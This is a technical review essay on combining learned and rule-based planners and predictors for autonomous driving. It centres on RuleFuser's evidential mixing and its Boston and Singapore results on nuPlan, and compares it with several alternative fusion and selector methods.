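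Earlier designs also combined rules with learned planners. Some penalise rule-breaking during training, and others add a filter that corrects the network's output. Patrikar and colleagues point out that the rules in these designs have the same influence on a familiar street as on an unfamiliar one.

In tests on nuPlan recordings, RuleFuser's plans had better safety scores than those of the learned planner or the rule-based planner alone, both where it was trained and in a new city. The advantage over the rule-based planner was small in Singapore and larger in Boston. RuleFuser's plans were less like human driving than the learned planner's.

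### Two planners, one set of paths

In RuleFuser, the learned planner and the rule-based planner score the same set of candidate paths, so engineers can add the two scores for each path. Planning becomes a choice among a limited number of options, which is the kind of problem Posterior Networks handle.

The network receives the past movements of the ego vehicle and nearby road users, the map, the route and one candidate path at a time. It estimates the evidence for that path with a normalizing flow, as a Posterior Network does.

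A Posterior Network has a separate flow for each outcome, but RuleFuser uses one flow for all candidates because it generates new candidates for each scene. Path 12 may be a left turn at one junction and a straight line at the next, so a separate flow for path 12 would have nothing consistent to learn.

The network also estimates a small correction to each candidate, because the human driver's path rarely matches one of the curves exactly. Training adjusts the correction only for the candidate closest to the human's path. The rules score the uncorrected curve, but the final plan includes the correction. Low evidence does not shrink the correction, so in an unfamiliar scene the car could follow a slightly different path from the one the rules scored. This seems to have done little harm in Singapore, where RuleFuser's plans left the road no more often than the rule-based planner's.

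### From two sets of counts to one path

The rule-based planner converts its rewards into a probability *p*ₖ for each path. RuleFuser multiplies these probabilities by a constant, *N*_prior, to obtain the prior pseudo-counts:

β_prior = *N*_prior × *p*

If *N*_prior is 100, the rules count for as much as 100 training examples. The network supplies its own pseudo-counts, *n*, and RuleFuser adds the two:

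β_post = β_prior + *n*

The addition follows from Bayes' rule. A Dirichlet distribution with counts β over the path probabilities *q* has a density proportional to the product of the terms *q*ₖ^(βₖ − 1). If drivers in the same situation had chosen path *k* *n*ₖ times, the probability of those choices would be proportional to the product of the terms *q*ₖ^(*n*ₖ). Multiplying the two adds the exponents and gives another Dirichlet distribution, with counts β + *n*. No traffic scene repeats exactly, so the method uses the network's estimates in place of true counts.

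Suppose a van is parked partly in the ego vehicle's lane, and three candidate paths lead safely past it. Path A stays near the planned route, path B leaves more room, and path C swings out further at an angle. The rules favour A. In the training recordings, most drivers left more room, so the network gives B 80% of its evidence. With *N*_prior at 100, the results are:

| Path | Prior counts | Evidence on a familiar street | Mixed probability | Evidence on an unfamiliar street | Mixed probability |
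|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 100 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.60 |
| B | 20 | 800 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.30 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 |

The network's evidence is in the same proportions on both streets. Only the amount differs, and it changes the choice from B to A.

The mixed probability is a weighted average. If *E* is the total evidence for the scene, then:

probability of path *k* = *w* × *p*ₖ + (1 − *w*) × *n*ₖ/*E*, where *w* = *N*_prior / (*N*_prior + *E*)

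The rules have a weight *w* of 9% on the familiar street and 83% on the unfamiliar one.

As a planner, RuleFuser takes the path with the highest probability, whereas a predictor can pass on all the probabilities. The chosen path can therefore change abruptly even though the probabilities change smoothly with the evidence. In this example, the choice switches from A to B when the total evidence passes about 71. If the evidence fluctuated around that figure as the car approached the van, the plan could alternate between A and B from one update to the next.

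Adding the counts can also select a path that neither planner ranks first. Suppose the prior counts for three paths are 50, 45 and 5, and the evidence counts are 5, 45 and 50. The totals are 55, 90 and 55, so the system selects the second path, which each planner scores nearly as high as its top path. A system that switched between the two planners would never select it.

Engineers set *N*_prior and can change it without retraining the network, because the network learns its evidence without reference to the rules. Doubling *N*_prior in the van example raises the switching point from 71 to 143. The system follows the learned planner when *N*_prior is very low and the rules when it is very high.

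### The Boston and Singapore results

Patrikar and colleagues trained the network on nuPlan recordings from Boston and tested it in Boston and Singapore, then repeated the experiment with the cities reversed. The purely learned planner has the same design as RuleFuser, but it gives every path the same prior count. Each plan covers three seconds.

They tried 15 values of *N*_prior. The table shows the one with the best safety score on separate recordings from the home city, so they did not use the new city to tune the system. A collision means the plan runs into the recorded path of another road user. The evidence is the total for all candidate paths.

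| Tested in | Planner | Trained in | ADE | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Safety score (lower is better) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Rules | – | 1.04 m | 1.12% | 0.03% | 0.76 | – |
| Boston | Learned | Boston | 0.41 m | 0.76% | 0.10% | 0.55 | – |
| Boston | RuleFuser | Boston | 0.70 m | 0.74% | 0.05% | 0.51 | 10.4 million |
| Boston | Learned | Singapore | 0.57 m | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.75 | – |
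| Boston | RuleFuser | Singapore | 0.85 m | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.61 | 0.85 million |
| Singapore | Rules | – | 1.08 m | 0.36% | 0.01% | 0.25 | – |
| Singapore | Learned | Singapore | 0.44 m | 0.39% | 0.14% | 0.31 | – |
| Singapore | RuleFuser | Singapore | 0.80 m | 0.29% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 1.07 million |
| Singapore | Learned | Boston | 0.76 m | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.55 | – |
| Singapore | RuleFuser | Boston | 0.96 m | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.23 | 3.5 million |

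The safety score uses a hierarchy of two rules, with avoiding collisions ranked above staying on the road. A plan scores 0 if it follows both rules, 33 if it only leaves the road, 67 if it only collides, and 100 if it does both. The average score is therefore about two thirds of the collision rate plus one third of the off-road rate.

A single score can hide a change in the kind of error. The learned planner trained in Boston scored 0.55 in both Boston and Singapore, but in Singapore it had fewer collisions and left the road more than four times as often.

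The collision rate was lower because the streets were quieter, with an average of 3.23 neighbouring vehicles in the Singapore scenes and 11.26 in the Boston scenes. The Boston-trained planner had a 51% higher collision rate than a learned planner trained in Singapore on the same streets, and it left the road about three times as often.

### How much of the gain comes from mixing

Patrikar and colleagues report a safety improvement of 38.43% in unfamiliar cities, averaged over two results. In Singapore, the Boston-trained system's score improved by 58.18%, from 0.55 with the learned planner to 0.23 with RuleFuser. In Boston, the Singapore-trained system's score improved by 18.67%, from 0.75 to 0.61.

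Both percentages compare RuleFuser with the learned planner. In Singapore the rule-based planner alone scored 0.25, so dropping the network would have achieved 0.30 points of the 0.32-point improvement. The remaining difference in collisions, between 0.36% and 0.34%, is two in 10,000 plans. The results have no error bars, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Boston provides better evidence for mixing, even though its percentage is smaller. The rule-based planner scored 0.76 there (lower is better), no better than the Singapore-trained learned planner's 0.75, but RuleFuser scored 0.61. RuleFuser left the road as rarely as the rule-based planner and had fewer collisions than either planner alone.

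Patrikar and colleagues attribute this to RuleFuser favouring whichever planner suits the scene. Paths that both planners rank highly, but neither ranks first, could also contribute. Counting how often RuleFuser chose such paths, and how often they led to collisions, would help separate the two explanations.

The gain also depends on the test city. In Singapore, RuleFuser improved on the learned planner by 58% when both were trained on data from Boston and by 35% when both were trained on data from Singapore. In Boston, the improvements were 19% with training data from Singapore and 7% with training data from Boston. On average, mixing helped more in a new city than in the training city, but it also helped more in Singapore than in Boston regardless of where the training data came from.

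Traffic density probably explains part of this pattern. The rule-based planner relies on constant-velocity forecasts, which do less harm when there are few other cars. Its collision rate was about three times as high in Boston as in Singapore, close to the ratio of neighbouring vehicles in the two cities. A company moving from a quiet city to a crowded one can therefore expect the rules to perform worse than the Singapore result suggests.

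Patrikar and colleagues also call it remarkable that RuleFuser, trained only in Boston, was safer in Singapore (0.23) than a learned planner trained there (0.31). But the rule-based planner was also safer than the local learned planner, without any training, so this result is better evidence for the rules than for the mixing. In Boston, by contrast, a learned planner trained locally scored 0.55, better than the 0.61 of a RuleFuser trained in Singapore.

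### The cost in human likeness

RuleFuser's ADE was always between those of the two planners it combines. In Boston, where the learned planner was trained, RuleFuser's ADE was 0.70 metres, compared with 0.41 metres for the learned planner alone. RuleFuser chose the candidate closest to the human's path in 56% of scenes there, compared with 75% for the learned planner.

Evidential mixing is meant to rely on the network where it has plenty of relevant data, and the Boston-trained network has the most in Boston. Although a larger distance from the human's path is not necessarily worse driving, improving the safety score there from 0.55 to 0.51 does not justify a 71% rise in distance error.

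Part of the reason is that Patrikar and colleagues chose *N*_prior for safety alone. A lower value would keep RuleFuser closer to human driving in its home city but would also weaken the rules' influence in the new one. The size of this trade-off depends on how sharply the evidence separates the two cities.

The separation was modest. For the network trained in Boston, average evidence in Singapore was about a third of the Boston level. For the network trained in Singapore, average evidence in Boston was still about four fifths of the Singapore level. If engineers set *N*_prior so that the rules had half the weight in an average home scene, the rules would have 75% of the weight in an average scene abroad with the Boston-trained network, but only 56% with the Singapore-trained one.

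The distance errors show a similar pattern. When RuleFuser was trained in Boston, its ADE was 46% of the way from the learned planner's to the rule-based planner's in Boston, and 63% of the way in Singapore. When it was trained in Singapore, the figures were 56% in Singapore and 60% in Boston. ADE is only a rough guide to how much weight the rules had, but these figures suggest that the Singapore-trained system gave them about the same weight in both cities.

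Evidence should not fall to zero in a new city, because many scenes there are still ordinary. Evidence fell more in the transfer where the network's forecasts deteriorated more. The learned planner's ADE rose by 85% from Boston to Singapore, but by only 30% in the other direction. This is encouraging, although two transfers are too few to establish that evidence tracks error. Citywide averages also cannot show whether evidence fell in the scenes where the network was wrong.

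The scale of the pseudo-counts also varies widely between networks. In an earlier version of RuleFuser, Patrikar and colleagues reported an average pseudo-count of 78 billion for a Boston scene and 54 billion for a Singapore one. Two later planning networks of the same design differed tenfold in their pseudo-counts in the city where they were trained. A value of *N*_prior that suits one network could therefore have almost no effect on another, and engineers would have to retune it after each retraining.

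### Comparison with a fixed weight

If the measure of evidence is useful, RuleFuser should do better than a system that gives the rules the same weight everywhere. Patrikar and colleagues tested this with a simple average of the two planners' probabilities:

*q* = λ × *q*_learned + (1 − λ) × *q*_rules

The RuleFuser paper varied λ from 0 to 1 in the fixed mix and *N*_prior in RuleFuser, then plotted distance error against safety score for each setting, combining the tests in both cities. Whichever city the networks were trained in, RuleFuser reached better safety scores than the fixed mix. Several of its intermediate settings were also safer than either planner alone.

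This is the most direct evidence that weighting by familiarity helps. But because the plots combine the two cities, some of the advantage could come from just telling the cities apart. The learned planner, which was trained in Boston, was safer than the rules there but much less safe than the rules in Singapore. A company always knows which city its cars are in, so it could use one fixed weight for Boston and another for Singapore, which might have done just as well.

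That explanation is less convincing for the network trained in Singapore. The rules were safer than this learned planner in Singapore but no safer in Boston, so giving them more weight in Boston would have had little benefit on average. RuleFuser's advantage over the fixed mix in that test is more likely to come from differences between scenes within each city. A comparison with the best fixed weight for each city would show whether it does. The published curves come without a number for the size of the advantage or a test of whether it could be due to chance.

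### Weaker results for predicting other drivers

The same system can forecast another vehicle's path, but the route is then unknown. In their earlier version, Patrikar and colleagues used rules in which a vehicle keeps to its lane and, where the lane divides, takes the branch that requires the least turning. The rules therefore give wrong predictions for many drivers who turn.

For the later version, Patrikar and colleagues trained predictors in Boston and tested them on three-second forecasts. These are the results for each predictor's most probable forecast:

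| Tested in | Predictor | ADE | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Learned | 0.47 m | 0.75% | 0.15% |
| Boston | Rules | 1.30 m | 1.16% | 0.03% |
| Boston | RuleFuser | 0.54 m | 0.66% | 0.15% |
| Singapore | Learned | 0.88 m | 0.67% | 0.90% |
| Singapore | Rules | 1.21 m | 0.37% | 0.01% |
| Singapore | RuleFuser | 0.92 m | 0.55% | 0.51% |

In Singapore, RuleFuser improved on the learned predictor but did much worse than the rules on both safety measures. Combining these rates as in the planning score gives about 0.75 for the learned predictor, 0.54 for RuleFuser and 0.25 for the rules. RuleFuser's improvement over the learned predictor is therefore 28%, about half the planner's improvement.

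RuleFuser also seems to have given the rules less weight here than when it planned. Its ADE was only 8% of the way from the learned predictor's to the rules' in Boston and 12% in Singapore, compared with 46% and 63% in planning. The weaker safety results may therefore reflect this lower weight as much as the missing route.

A low weight makes sense for a predictor, which forecasts where other drivers will go, because a forecast off the road is dangerous only if it misleads the planner. RuleFuser lost little accuracy in its top forecast. In Singapore, the best of its five most probable forecasts was off by 0.46 metres, compared with 0.47 for the learned predictor and 0.81 for the rules alone.

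The earlier version had similar results on four-second forecasts. In Singapore, 6.6% of the learned predictor's top forecasts left the road, compared with 3.0% for RuleFuser and 0.7% for the rules. The learned predictor's rate was about seven times as high as in the later version, which used a shorter forecast and a different way of reading the map, so the ranking of the three methods is more dependable than any of the rates.

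### What the tests leave out

All these tests are open-loop. They probably exaggerate the danger of rear-end collisions, but they could miss other dangers, since many mistakes take longer than three seconds to lead to a collision.

Evidential mixing could have an advantage in closed-loop driving. If a learned planner drifted into positions absent from its training data, the evidence should fall, and the rules should gain weight and steer the car back towards its route. An open-loop test always returns the car to the human's path, so RuleFuser cannot make this recovery. Such a test also cannot show whether the plan alternates between two paths when the evidence is close to a switching point.

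Patrikar's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking the Safety Case for Risk-Aware Social Embodied Intelligence* (2025), repeats the same results and still lists closed-loop tests in nuPlan as future work. It also proposes adding other information to the measure of familiarity, such as the network's recent performance and how critical the situation is.

The choice of simulator will affect how well planners that use rules score. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the simple formula that drives the other cars in nuPlan with more realistic behaviour. Rule-based planners and a hybrid planner that relies on rules scored lower in this version. Their earlier scores had benefited from simulated drivers who were easy to deal with, and RuleFuser's rules might benefit in the same way.

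### The same method with physics in place of rules

*PIETRA* (Cai, Queeney and colleagues, 2024) adds counts in the same way for off-road robots. Its network estimates how much the wheels will slip and how far the robot will tilt on the ground ahead. The prior comes from simple physics, in which traction decreases with steeper slopes or taller vegetation, and the heights of the ground under the four wheels determine the tilt.

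The group's previous system detected unfamiliar terrain and avoided it. That can be needlessly cautious, because a robot trained only on flat ground and turf may still be able to climb a ramp. A physics prior gives the robot a usable estimate for the ramp, so it can decide whether to cross it.

Cai and colleagues also add a term to the training loss that keeps the network's estimates close to the physics. This term improves estimates on terrain slightly unlike the training data. On very different terrain, networks trained with the loss term alone still did badly, while the full system fell back on the prior. The best results in their tests required both the loss term and the prior. RuleFuser has only the prior, so training its network to stay closer to the rules might help on moderately unfamiliar streets.

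PIETRA's tests included real robots, whose navigation improved in environments very different from the training data. Unlike RuleFuser's plans, PIETRA's estimates were used for driving. However, a physics prior is easier to get right than traffic rules, because gravity is the same everywhere and a slope does not react to the robot, while the best path through traffic depends on local customs and on what other drivers do.

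### Rules in the network's weights

An alternative method trains the network on the rules before training it on human driving. Schlauch, Wirth and Klein (2024), in *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction*, first train a predictor to identify which of 415 candidate paths stay on the road. They then train it on recorded driving, with a penalty for moving its weights away from the values learned in the first stage. In the output layer, the penalty is stronger for weights that the first stage determined more precisely.

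*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) extends this with rules on red lights, right of way and pedestrian crossings. A language model converts each written rule into a program that labels the candidate paths, and a person checks the program. Its predictor, SHIFT, also has a new output layer that separates epistemic uncertainty from uncertainty about what drivers will do.

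Both groups tested six-second forecasts on nuScenes. The table shows the ADE of the most probable forecast, in metres:

| Trained in | Tested in | No rules (2024) | Stay-on-road rule (2024) | More rules, old output layer (2025) | SHIFT (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 4.62 | 4.50 | 4.39 | 4.27 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 4.48 | 4.43 | 4.35 | 4.28 |
| Boston | Singapore | 4.94 | 4.82 | 4.65 | 4.48 |
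| Singapore | Boston | 5.38 | 5.36 | 5.17 | 4.97 |

Manas and colleagues publish the figures in the "stay-on-road" column under the label "without rules". In all four tests, these figures are identical to those Schlauch and colleagues had reported for the predictor with that rule, so the label is probably a mistake. The proper baseline is the 2024 results without rules, and SHIFT improves on them by slightly more than the 2025 paper suggests.

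SHIFT improved on that baseline by 9% when trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, and by 8% in the other direction. When trained and tested in the same city, it improved by 8% in Boston and 4% in Singapore, whereas RuleFuser's distance error rose in the city where it was trained. The two methods' errors in metres are not comparable, because SHIFT forecasts twice as far ahead and is a predictor rather than a planner.

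Much of SHIFT's improvement came from the new output layer. With training data from both cities, the old predictor without rules had an ADE of 4.53 metres. SHIFT had an ADE of 4.22 metres without rules and 4.15 metres with them, so the rules accounted for 0.07 metres of the 0.38-metre improvement.

The stay-on-road rule also made little difference when predictors trained in one American city were tested in others. When Schlauch and colleagues trained predictors in Palo Alto and tested them in the other five Argoverse 2 cities, the ADE was 4.55 metres without the rule and 4.57 metres with it. For predictors trained in Miami, the ADE was 4.15 metres without the rule and 4.17 metres with it.

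If a model is taught the rules in advance, engineers can't increase the rules' influence in a new city without retraining, and a change in the law means repeating both stages. With RuleFuser, they can change *N*_prior or rewrite a rule immediately. Manas and colleagues did not measure collisions or off-road forecasts, so their results do not show which method is safer.

### Choosing a whole plan without measuring evidence

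Other systems combine learned and rule-based planners without estimating how much training data supports each path. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a system that checks both planners' plans for safety and then selects one at every step. The system treats each planner as a black box, so engineers can use it with an existing network that produces no pseudo-counts.

Its results come from closed-loop driving, unlike RuleFuser's. On a standard set of nuPlan scenes, its rule-based and learned planners each had 25 at-fault collisions, and the combination had 16. On interPlan, a set of unusual and highly interactive scenes, the combination scored 22.8% higher than the better of the two planners. *SAH-Drive* (2025) also switches between a rule-based and a learned planner, based on the scores of their plans and the type of scenario.

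These systems show that two planners can be safer together than either is alone, even without a measure of evidence. Such a measure may still be needed, because a safety check depends on forecasts of other road users, which can also be wrong in a new city. A direct test would compare RuleFuser with a system like Mosaic, using the same two planners in both, in a simulated city absent from the learned planner's training data.

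## Choosing between predictors by track record or by a learned selector

RuleFuser weights its two planners by how familiar the scene is, but forecasts are not always more accurate in familiar scenes. Wang and colleagues call deciding when and how to switch between or combine models a central challenge for such systems. Two alternatives evaluate the forecasts themselves. One compares each predictor's recent forecasts with what road users then did. The other trains a network to pick the better forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

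### Updating belief after each movement

Multi-Predictor Fusion runs a learned predictor, Trajectron++, alongside the four-rule predictor described earlier. For each road user, Veer and colleagues keep a belief *b*₁ that the learned predictor fits that person's behaviour better, and a belief *b*₂ = 1 − *b*₁ in the rules. Every half second, the system compares the road user's new position with the positions that the two predictors had forecast for that moment. It then updates the belief in two steps:

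α = (*L*₁ × *b*₁) / (*L*₂ × *b*₂)

new *b*₁ = (1 − γ) × α^η / (1 + α^η) + γ × *b*₀

*L*₁ and *L*₂ measure how well each forecast fitted the new position. The constant η, between 0 and 1, makes each update smaller than in ordinary Bayesian updating. The constant γ pulls the belief back towards its starting value *b*₀, in case the road user changes behaviour.

Suppose both beliefs start at 0.5 and the learned forecast fits four times as well, so α = 4. With η = 0.5, α^η is 2, and the first fraction is 2/3. With γ = 0.1, the new belief in the learned predictor is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65. The system outputs 20 forecasts per road user and draws each from one of the two predictors according to the beliefs, so about 13 of the 20 would come from the learned predictor.

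If the learned forecasts keep fitting four times as well, the belief in them rises to 0.71, then 0.73, and levels off at about 0.75. If the rules then fit four times as well, a single update lowers it to 0.47. The belief therefore changes quickly but never gets close to 0 or 1.

In their tests, Veer and colleagues set η to only 0.1. At that value, the first update in the example would give a belief of 0.53, and no run of similar observations could raise it above 0.54. The published beliefs in the rules were similar, averaging 0.53 or 0.54 on each of the three datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.06.

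### Results on three datasets

The table shows errors in metres for four-second forecasts. The last column shows how far each predictor trailed the best of the three, averaged over eight measures.

| Dataset | Predictor | ADE of all 20 forecasts | minADE | Final error of the best forecast, worst tenth of cases | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan-mini | Learned | 2.38 | 0.87 | 4.45 | 39.6% |
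| nuPlan-mini | Rules | 1.66 | 0.96 | 9.10 | 71.0% |
| nuPlan-mini | Fusion | 1.95 | 0.54 | 3.41 | 4.4% |
| nuScenes | Learned | 2.40 | 0.81 | 3.49 | 18.2% |
| nuScenes | Rules | 1.82 | 0.95 | 9.11 | 64.7% |
| nuScenes | Fusion | 2.09 | 0.54 | 3.73 | 5.2% |
| Lyft | Learned | 2.78 | 1.05 | 5.07 | 8.4% |
| Lyft | Rules | 2.36 | 1.53 | 14.93 | 79.1% |
| Lyft | Fusion | 2.55 | 0.85 | 5.18 | 4.3% |

Fusion was the most consistent of the three and had the lowest minADE on every dataset, but it is less clear that using the track record produced these results. A system that ignored the record and always took 54% of its forecasts from the rules would have an ADE of 2.09 metres on nuScenes and 2.55 on Lyft, exactly the published figures. On nuPlan-mini, a constant 53% would give 2.00 metres, compared with fusion's 1.95.

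The lower minADE probably comes mostly from variety, since ten forecasts from each of two very different predictors cover more possibilities than 20 from one. Veer and colleagues also found that the smallest η they tried worked best on average across the datasets. The average shortfall was 4.6% with η at 0.1 and 6.3% with η at 1. As η approaches zero, the system approaches a constant even split between the predictors, which would have been a useful comparison.

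With two predictors running, each forecast took about 87 milliseconds per road user. The rule-based predictor took 70 of those, while the belief update took about 0.01 milliseconds.

### Switching to a planning-based predictor

An earlier paper, *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021), tried switching completely between two predictors, a small recurrent network and a model that treats each driver as a planner. The second predictor learns from data how much drivers value progress, comfort and distance from others, then computes the path that best serves those preferences.

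In one test, the training data contained only cars that left a roundabout by one exit, and the test data included all exits. In another, the researchers trained on one map and tested on others. Each forecast covered 30 steps, or three seconds. These are the average displacement errors in metres:

| Method | Familiar exit | All exits | Familiar map | New maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor only | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.37 | 1.69 |
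| Planning-based predictor only | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Switch if five networks disagree | 0.55 | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Switch if a classifier flags the forecast | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Switch after checking 0.5 s of movement | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Switch after checking 3 s of movement | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The learned predictor often forecast sharp turns towards the only exit in its training data. The planning-based predictor was much steadier, but it helped that both predictors were given the path each driver was going to follow. In real traffic, a predictor would have to infer that path, and in Multi-Predictor Fusion the rule-based predictor's largest errors came from inferring the wrong lane.

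Checking three seconds of movement identified every bad forecast, but the forecast covers only three seconds, so the check amounts to comparing the forecast with what actually happened. The last row is better read as a rough upper limit on how well switching between predictors could work than as the performance of a usable system.

Checking half a second is practical but less reliable. It correctly classified only 52% of forecasts as good or bad on the familiar map, compared with 85% on new maps. The resulting errors in metres were still low, which suggests that many of its mistakes involved forecasts of similar quality.

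Veer and colleagues compared their fusion method with this kind of switch, using a three-second window and five different thresholds. On nuPlan-mini, fusion trailed the best result by an average of 0.4%, compared with 14.7% for the best threshold. They attribute the advantage to fusion's faster response. Fusion probably also benefited from more varied forecasts, because a switch takes all 20 from the same predictor. On Lyft, however, the best switches had a lower ADE than fusion in the worst tenth of cases, 6.23 metres compared with 6.63.

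### What a short track record misses

At the Boston junction, the oncoming driver slows down. One predictor forecasts that the car will turn, and the other that it will let someone pass and then continue straight. For the next half second, the two forecasts may be almost identical, so the predictors' track records give no reason to prefer either. The difference shows only when the car starts to turn, and by then the ego vehicle may have committed to a course. The predictors also have no track record for a car that has just come into view.

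A method that waits for stronger evidence reacts more slowly. Guo and Su's error monitor took an average of 8.2 steps to detect a change when they gave it the distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 steps when they did not. At two steps per second, that is about four to six seconds. The monitor waits because it has to avoid false alarms, whereas Multi-Predictor Fusion can shift its belief a little after every observation. Each of these shifts has little effect, whether it is right or wrong.

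Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Plug-and-Play Physics-informed Learning using Uncertainty Quantified Port-Hamiltonian Models*, use a statistical test to decide when to switch to a physics-based model. The test uses conformal prediction to set a limit from the errors seen in ordinary conditions, and the system switches when the observed motion falls outside that limit. This gives engineers a principled threshold, but the system can respond only after it observes unusual motion.

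### A track record for a whole city

A slow signal is less of a problem for choosing a predictor to suit a city. Tong, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors*, trained three predictors of the same design on nuPlan recordings from Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas. They added a rule-based predictor in some tests and kept one set of weights for the whole stream of observations, not one for each road user.

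Their algorithm, SQUINT, tracks each predictor's regret:

regret = total loss of the mixture − total loss of that predictor

If a predictor has a large positive regret, the system would have done better to rely on it, so its weight rises. The algorithm also accounts for how much the differences in loss have varied. When the loss is the negative of the probability given to the observed position, the mixture's average loss provably approaches that of the best single predictor. A standard algorithm has a similar guarantee, but SQUINT converged about 25 times faster in a test on Las Vegas data.

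In Pittsburgh, where none of the three predictors had been trained, the weights settled on the Boston predictor. The mixture did better than any of the three alone and nearly as well as a predictor trained in Pittsburgh. On the Lyft dataset, Tong and colleagues used a different loss, based on the distance to the next observed position, to include the rules. The learned predictors transferred poorly there, and the rules quickly received most of the weight.

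In Pittsburgh, the same loss favoured the rule-based predictor even though that predictor's average final error was high. Tong and colleagues attribute the high error to cases where the predictor assumed the wrong lane. Such a mistake barely increases a loss based on the next position, because a car about to turn is still close to where the wrong forecast put it.

They also joined recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Singapore and Pittsburgh into one sequence. The algorithm's input didn't indicate when the city changed, yet its weights moved to the best predictor for each city. It can adapt this way because the influence of old observations halves about every 6,900 steps. That rate suits a car moving between cities but is far too slow for a single unfamiliar junction. A fleet could gather the observations sooner by pooling them across its cars.

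### Training a selector

A learned selector can choose a predictor before the road user moves. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on the learned predictor's own forecasts, labelling a forecast as bad if its error was more than two standard deviations above average. The classifier learned only from familiar data, but it cut the error on new maps from 1.69 to 0.74 metres. They attribute this to recognisable signs of failure, such as leaving the road or ignoring a stop sign, though a wrong but plausible forecast would not show such signs.

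Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, train a selector to compare two forecasts instead. One comes from a large learned predictor, MTR, and the other assumes constant velocity. The selector gives each forecast a score *R*, and the system outputs the forecast with the higher score. For each training pair, the recording shows which forecast was closer, and the loss is:

loss = −log σ(*R*_better − *R*_worse)

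Here σ should be the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the better forecast scores 2 and the worse one 1, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the better forecast's score relative to the worse one's. The paper describes σ as a ReLU, which returns zero for every negative input. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the loss would fail whenever the worse forecast scores higher, which is the case training needs to correct. This is probably a mistake, since the loss comes from work on training language models with human preferences, where σ is the logistic function.

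The selector trains at the same time as MTR. Early in training, MTR's forecasts are poor and often worse than constant-velocity forecasts, but later they are usually better. The selector therefore learns from a wide range of bad forecasts, including kinds that a fully trained MTR would rarely produce on familiar roads.

### Transfer between Waymo and Argoverse

The researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other, with no further training. Errors are in metres:

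| Trained on | Tested on | Method | minADE | Best final error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | Argoverse | MTR | 0.41 | 0.84 | 6% |
| Waymo | Argoverse | MTR | 6.85 | 12.88 | 66% |
| – | Argoverse | Constant velocity | 3.27 | 8.04 | 57% |
| Waymo | Argoverse | Switch if three MTRs disagree | 4.19 | 9.98 | 59% |
| Waymo | Argoverse | Learned selector | 3.05 | 7.14 | 54% |
| Waymo | Waymo | MTR | 0.75 | 1.53 | 15% |
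| Argoverse | Waymo | MTR | 5.03 | 9.79 | 74% |
| – | Waymo | Constant velocity | 6.57 | 16.64 | 90% |
| Argoverse | Waymo | Switch if three MTRs disagree | 6.15 | 14.97 | 85% |
| Argoverse | Waymo | Learned selector | 4.41 | 8.38 | 67% |

The selector had a lower error than either of its candidates in both directions, and replacing MTR with another predictor, Wayformer, gave almost the same results. Switching based on disagreement gave an error between those of the two candidates, so it was worse than always using the better one.

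On Argoverse, most of the selector's improvement over MTR came from replacing the network with constant velocity, which alone accounts for 3.59 of the 3.81 metres. The transfer to Waymo is better evidence for selection, because adding constant velocity reduced the error by 12% there even though it was the worse candidate.

The paper's table shows that constant velocity beat MTR when the network moved from Waymo to Argoverse, but the discussion gives the direction as Argoverse to Waymo. A separate experiment supports the table, since a selector trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse improved on MTR by more than half.

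### Whether data formats explain part of the gap

Unfamiliar streets alone are unlikely to explain an error 17 times that of a local model. When Feng and colleagues put the datasets into a common format, a Waymo-trained MTR had only 1.8 times the error of a local one on Argoverse 2. An MTR trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo had 2.2 times the local error, compared with 6.7 times here. MTR's score is also the best of six forecasts, while constant velocity makes only one, so the comparison should have favoured MTR.

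Li and colleagues state that the input representation and format were the same for both datasets, but the datasets may still have differed in other ways, such as the spacing of map points. The forecast length is also uncertain, because their standard forecast covers eight seconds but the Argoverse release they cite consists of five-second recordings. Such a test requires adjusting the forecast length to the dataset, as in *RetroMotion* (2025), whose Waymo-trained model forecasts six seconds for the Argoverse 2 test and five for another dataset.

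One result is evidence against a crude error such as swapped axes. The selector improved on MTR by 4.1% at the first time step, 0.1 seconds ahead, and by 57.3% at the eightieth. A network that predicted the wrong direction of travel would have done far worse than constant velocity from the start. Subtler mismatches could still produce errors that grow over time, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the gap. A rerun in the common format would show how much of the gap remains.

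### The cost at home and the ceiling abroad

When all the test data came from Waymo, the dataset the selector was trained on, the selector did slightly worse than MTR alone. MTR is usually right on familiar data, so most of the selector's mistakes replace a good forecast with a worse one. The selector's advantage over MTR grew steadily as the researchers mixed more Argoverse data into the test set. Engineers could reduce the shortfall on Waymo data by having the selector drop the learned forecast only when the alternative scores clearly higher, but it would then make fewer corrections in a new city.

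A selector cannot improve the forecasts it chooses from. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* that the network may forecast an unfamiliar turn poorly and a constant-velocity model cannot forecast a turn at all, which would leave the selector with two poor forecasts. They instead build equations for vehicle steering and acceleration into the network. They also use a common data format, and for tests on nuScenes they train only on nuPlan's Pittsburgh scenes, because the two datasets share maps of other cities.

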